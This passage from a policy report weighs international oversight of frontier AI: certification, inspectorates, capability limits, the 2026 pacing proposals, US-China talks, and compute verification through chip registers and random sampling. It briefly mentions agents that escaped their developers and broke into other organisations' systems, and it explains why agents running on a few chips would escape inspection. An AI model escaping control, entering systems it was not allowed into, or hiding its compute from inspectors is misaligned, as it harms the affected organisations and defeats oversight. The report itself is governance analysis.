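The reporting chain ends at the EU's border. Australia belongs to the Network, so the AI Office probably knows whom to call in the Australian government, but no Network procedure requires the call. Australia plans its own reporting rules, which could eventually require the developer to tell the government directly. Barbados has hosted a summit on AI safety, but it does not belong to the Network and has no right to a warning. The port might learn of the break-in from a newspaper, or when someone uses the stolen passwords.

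The developer could alert those affected in Melbourne and Bridgetown on 4 March by writing to the owners of the systems its agent had entered, as OpenAI belatedly did for Medicare. Such an email would help the port in Bridgetown more than a confidential report in Brussels.

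## Proposals for binding joint oversight and the obstacles to them

Four designs for joint oversight would go further than the existing arrangements, and each would cost a participating government something.

| Design | What governments would agree | What each would give up |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | To accept each other's certificates for models | Its own tests before a foreign model goes on sale |
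| International inspectorate | To admit outside inspectors to laboratories and data centres | Some of its developers' secrets |
| Capability limits | To halt any model that passes an agreed danger level | The freedom to build beyond that level |
| Negotiated slowdown | To cap or delay the development of stronger models | Some or all of its lead over rivals |

### Certificates and inspectors

Governments already use mutual recognition for other products. EU and US medicines regulators, for example, accept each other's inspections of drug factories. For AI, an American body would test the Californian developer's model against agreed requirements and issue a certificate, which the AI Office would accept without repeating the tests.

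Governments would have to start licensing AI models at home before they could recognise each other's licences. The AI Act does not license models, and the American executive order of June 2026 rules out compulsory licensing. Article 39 of the Act lets the EU authorise assessment bodies in countries with which it has an agreement, but only for high-risk systems.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes certifying countries instead of companies. An International AI Organization would check whether each country's oversight meets common standards. Certified countries would ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. This would give the standards force without an international police force. But the penalty would be very hard to use against a large country. If the United States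 stayed outside, the EU would have to block American models and every European product built on them. The threat would work best against small countries, which do not train the strongest models.

Proposals for an inspectorate usually take the International Atomic Energy Agency as their model. Its inspectors visit nuclear sites, measure the material there and compare it with the country's records. The agency's board can report a breach to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone itself. Inspectors with similar rights over AI could have gone to San Francisco after the attack on Hugging Face and read the logs, which the AI Office has no power to do.

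Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI inspections than for nuclear ones, because an inspector cannot carry off a uranium stockpile but can take home knowledge of how a laboratory trains its best model. The American and Chinese governments would be very unlikely to admit each other's inspectors to laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. As a compromise, each country could license its own evaluators, like those who already work inside some American laboratories, while an international body sets what they must check and report. Allies might accept such reports from each other, but rivals would have to trust evaluators who live under the other side's laws.

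### Limits that trigger a halt

Under a capability limit, governments would agree on a test and on what must happen when a model passes it. The limit might be the ability to break into a hardened company network without help. A developer whose model reached it would have to stop training and keep the model locked down until its safeguards met an agreed standard.

Negotiators would have to set such a limit well beyond what current models can do. Two OpenAI models have already compromised the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, so a treaty that set the limit there would come too late to prevent models from gaining that ability. At the current pace, the length of tasks that agents can handle grows about 3.2-fold over six months but only about 1.2-fold over one month. If tests took place every six months, governments would need to set the limit far below the level they feared.

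Governments would also have to agree on the results. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, thinks judgements about which models to block will inevitably be contested, given the state of the science. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) still wants governments to have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own products. But the AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. An inspector can count chips without deciding whether a model is dangerous. However, a cap treats harmless and dangerous research alike.

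### A negotiated slowdown

One of the most detailed draft treaties is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Owners of more than 16 advanced chips would have to keep them in monitored facilities. The treaty would also ban research that could make the limits useless, such as ways to train equally strong models with much less computation. People could keep using existing models that are safe. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

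The AI Futures Project has its own plan for an international deal, but no longer expects the deal to come first. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that the United States could start with rules for its own developers and extend them to other countries later. They define pacing as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a certain level of capability. They argue that by slowing American models, the rules would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies learn from those models' outputs and could steal their designs.

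This is a serious answer to the claim that a country gains nothing by slowing down alone, but it depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying. Copying will matter less as Chinese developers find more of their own improvements.

### The calls for pacing in 2026

The idea of a slowdown reached a much wider public in July 2026, when more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The number of signatories later rose to 1,386. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible, but did not call for a slowdown itself. They wanted this effort because, they said, every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. A comment published with the letter adds that pacing works only if countries do it together,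 and that doing it badly could make things worse.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay in September with a three-step plan. First, companies would give independent evaluators access like an employee's. Second, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI. Third, the United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its chip export restrictions. Later that month, six AI companies and President Trump signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

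At the end of November, Amodei (2026) set out principles for an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators would work inside the companies. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

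Such a law would fill several of the AI Act's gaps. It would expressly cover models that a company uses only internally, and it would apply where most of the leading developers work. However, it would not bind developers in China. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long it would take to make the risks very small. Amodei thinks the right choices can achieve this, and Lifland takes this to mean that a slowdown in the United States would probably be enough. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Lifland therefore argues that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then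 try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, Lifland thinks American developers should resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Whether coordination is required depends largely on how many extra years safety research needs, which neither side can prove. The United States might manage alone if one extra year is enough, but almost certainly could not if ten are needed.

### How much time a delay buys

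Anthropic has also tried some of these measures on itself. It delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into stronger ones. The AI Futures Project estimated how much such measures would postpone the most consequential advances.

| Measure | Assumption | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One company delays a training run by six weeks | Its research continues in the meantime | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
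| 14-day wait before each new model helps with AI research | The wait applies throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research | About 2 weeks until AI can fully automate AI research, and 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | The rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months until the same two points |

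In the model, the six-week delay gains only two to three days because it postpones only the training run. Anthropic's researchers can spend those weeks improving their methods, and the later run then starts from a better design, which cancels about 95% of the delay. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low and stresses that the figures for longer waits are highly uncertain.

A waiting period, by contrast, applies again with every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's model themselves and found that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers continue to work with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain an extra year or two,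 and a waiting period alone would fall well short of that.

Gould and Bostock used the same model as the AI Futures Project, so their result is not independent confirmation. All of these figures depend on how much AI speeds up AI research, which is uncertain. They also measure only time, and Anthropic says it delayed its training run to improve security and alignment. Six weeks of such work could be worth more than the two or three days suggest. But a delay at one company does very little to slow the whole field.

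### Europe wants to pace AI and to catch up

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen took up the idea in her State of the Union address on 16 September. She called for pacing the development of frontier models and for international testing, and promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the UK and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Neither the United States nor China is on that list, although nearly all the developers that a slowdown would have to cover are based there.

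Talks with the laboratories were meant to follow, but by early December the Commission had not published any result from them. The AI Office separately sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about their escaped agents, but those requests were meant to enforce existing law and do not deal with the pace of development.

The agenda put competitiveness first when EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November for their first AI summit. *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate about how to catch up with the United States and China. The EU plans seven "gigafactories", large data centres for AI, but member states are still arguing over the money in the 2028 to 2034 budget. The leaders heard from Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral AI, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for warning about the dangers of AI. *EU leaders discuss how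 to boost Europe's AI industry while tackling risks* (Euronews, 2026) reports that they discussed both building an industry and developing the technology responsibly.

These aims are compatible if a limit applies only to the most capable models. Mistral could keep improving below the limit while American companies waited above it, and might catch up. The aims conflict if the limit is as low as 10^24 operations, because the gigafactories would then be built largely for training that the treaty banned. European leaders have not specified a level, which makes it easy for them to support pacing in general.

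American pressure is another obstacle. Trump has threatened the EU over its fine against Google. An import ban of the kind that Trager and colleagues propose would hurt American companies much more than a fine, and the US would probably retaliate more strongly.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China took a first step during Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026 by setting up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreeing to create a channel for warning each other of incidents. The White House and the Chinese State Council described the agreement in almost the same words, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

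Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue contains no commitment to slow development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that neither government had explained who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert. If a Chinese developer's agent broke into an American port's computers, Beijing could use the channel to warn Washington, but the published terms do not make clear whether Beijing would have to.

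At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that AI had some bad elements that people must manage carefully. But he opposed regulation that would control or stifle it, saying "we won't allow that to happen", according to Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). Xi called on the United States and China to coordinate to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

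The one substantive result concerned military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The two governments can therefore agree on a principle while they compete, but this one does not require either of them to slow its AI development.

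A common limit would hold back the United States more than China. Suppose American developers are six months ahead, and both countries agree to stop for a year once they reach a certain level. Chinese developers would catch up halfway through the American pause. This gives American officials good reason to hesitate. It is also a reason to treat Xi's support for coordination with some caution, since the country that is behind has less to lose from a limit. His support may still be sincere, because China would also suffer if an agent escaped from control.

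Bessent argues that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against cyberattacks that use Chinese models. He thinks China is probably "many years behind" in making its own advanced chips, but Chinese models are much closer to American ones. If a shortage of chips eventually holds Chinese developers back, the United States can slow down more than Bessent's argument about competition implies.

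There is also domestic opposition. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarizes an Axios report. The term means that established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. Terry (2026) reports a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, although leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft also called for limits at about the same time.

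The charge has some merit for audits and evaluators. If they cost €50 million a year, a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could easily afford them, while a start-up with a turnover of €30 million could not. But Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier companies, and few start-ups are frontier companies. The charge is weak for the waiting period, because a company that wanted to protect its lead would be unlikely to ask for a rule that holds back whoever has the strongest model and gives competitors time to catch up.

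### What inspectors could check

Even if the two governments wanted a limit, each would need a way to tell whether the other was keeping it. Large training runs are the easiest target because they need so many chips. A rough formula gives the number:

chips = training operations / (operations per chip per second × seconds)

Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. The table assumes that each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, and that training lasts 100 days.

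| Training operations | Chips needed | Electric power |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |

Satellites can spot a site that draws 400 megawatts because it needs its own power lines and a great deal of cooling equipment, but a 4-megawatt site could pass for an ordinary data centre. Newer chips need less space for the same work, so smaller training runs will become easier to hide.

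Inspectors could therefore start with the chips. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and they all depend on machines from a single Dutch manufacturer, ASML. Governments could register each chip when it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner says it is. ASML's position would give Europe a real part in enforcing an agreement, even though Europe has few leading developers. However, a chip's location does not show who is using it. In November 2026 the American government restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in data centres abroad, where they had been able to rent computing power that they could not buy.

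Checking what the chips are doing is harder. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Shavit proposes that software built into each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model the chip is training. The developer would keep records of the whole training run. An inspector could later pick some snapshots and ask the developer to prove, without making the model or its data public, that the declared run produced them. Parts of this method were still unsolved research problems at the time.

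Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a developer secretly used 1% of its chips for banned training, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them (1 − 0.99^300). These checks would miss unregistered chips in a hidden data centre, because inspectors can sample only the chips they know about. The register is therefore essential.

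### Why agents are harder to check than training

Running an agent takes far less hardware than training the model it runs on. A model with 70 billion parameters may take 2,900 chips 100 days to train. At one byte per parameter, the finished model takes up 70 gigabytes and just fits in the memory of one H100. The largest models need more hardware to run, but still a tiny fraction of what their training required.

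Random checks would rarely find such an agent. If it ran on one chip in 10,000, a check of 300 chips would find it only about 3% of the time. The 16-chip limit in the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would not catch it either, because 16 H100s could run many copies of a model that somebody else had already trained. The limit would stop small groups from secretly training a strong model, since the same 16 chips would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations.

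An inspector who found the chip might still not learn much. The Dublin firm's refund agent and an agent that breaks into networks may run on the same model and draw the same amount of power. The second is dangerous because of its instructions and the tools it can reach, which may be on other computers in other countries. To tell the two apart, the inspector would have to read what the agent was doing, including the private data of the firm's customers.

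Large numbers of agents are easier to detect because they need large data centres. If a company used hundreds of thousands of copies of a model to automate its research, a cap on computing power for AI research could apply to its data centres. Amodei's waiting period could also apply if evaluators inside the company had access to the records. Neither measure would reach a criminal group running a downloaded model on one server.

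Governments could therefore reliably check a model with dangerous abilities only before its developer released the weights.
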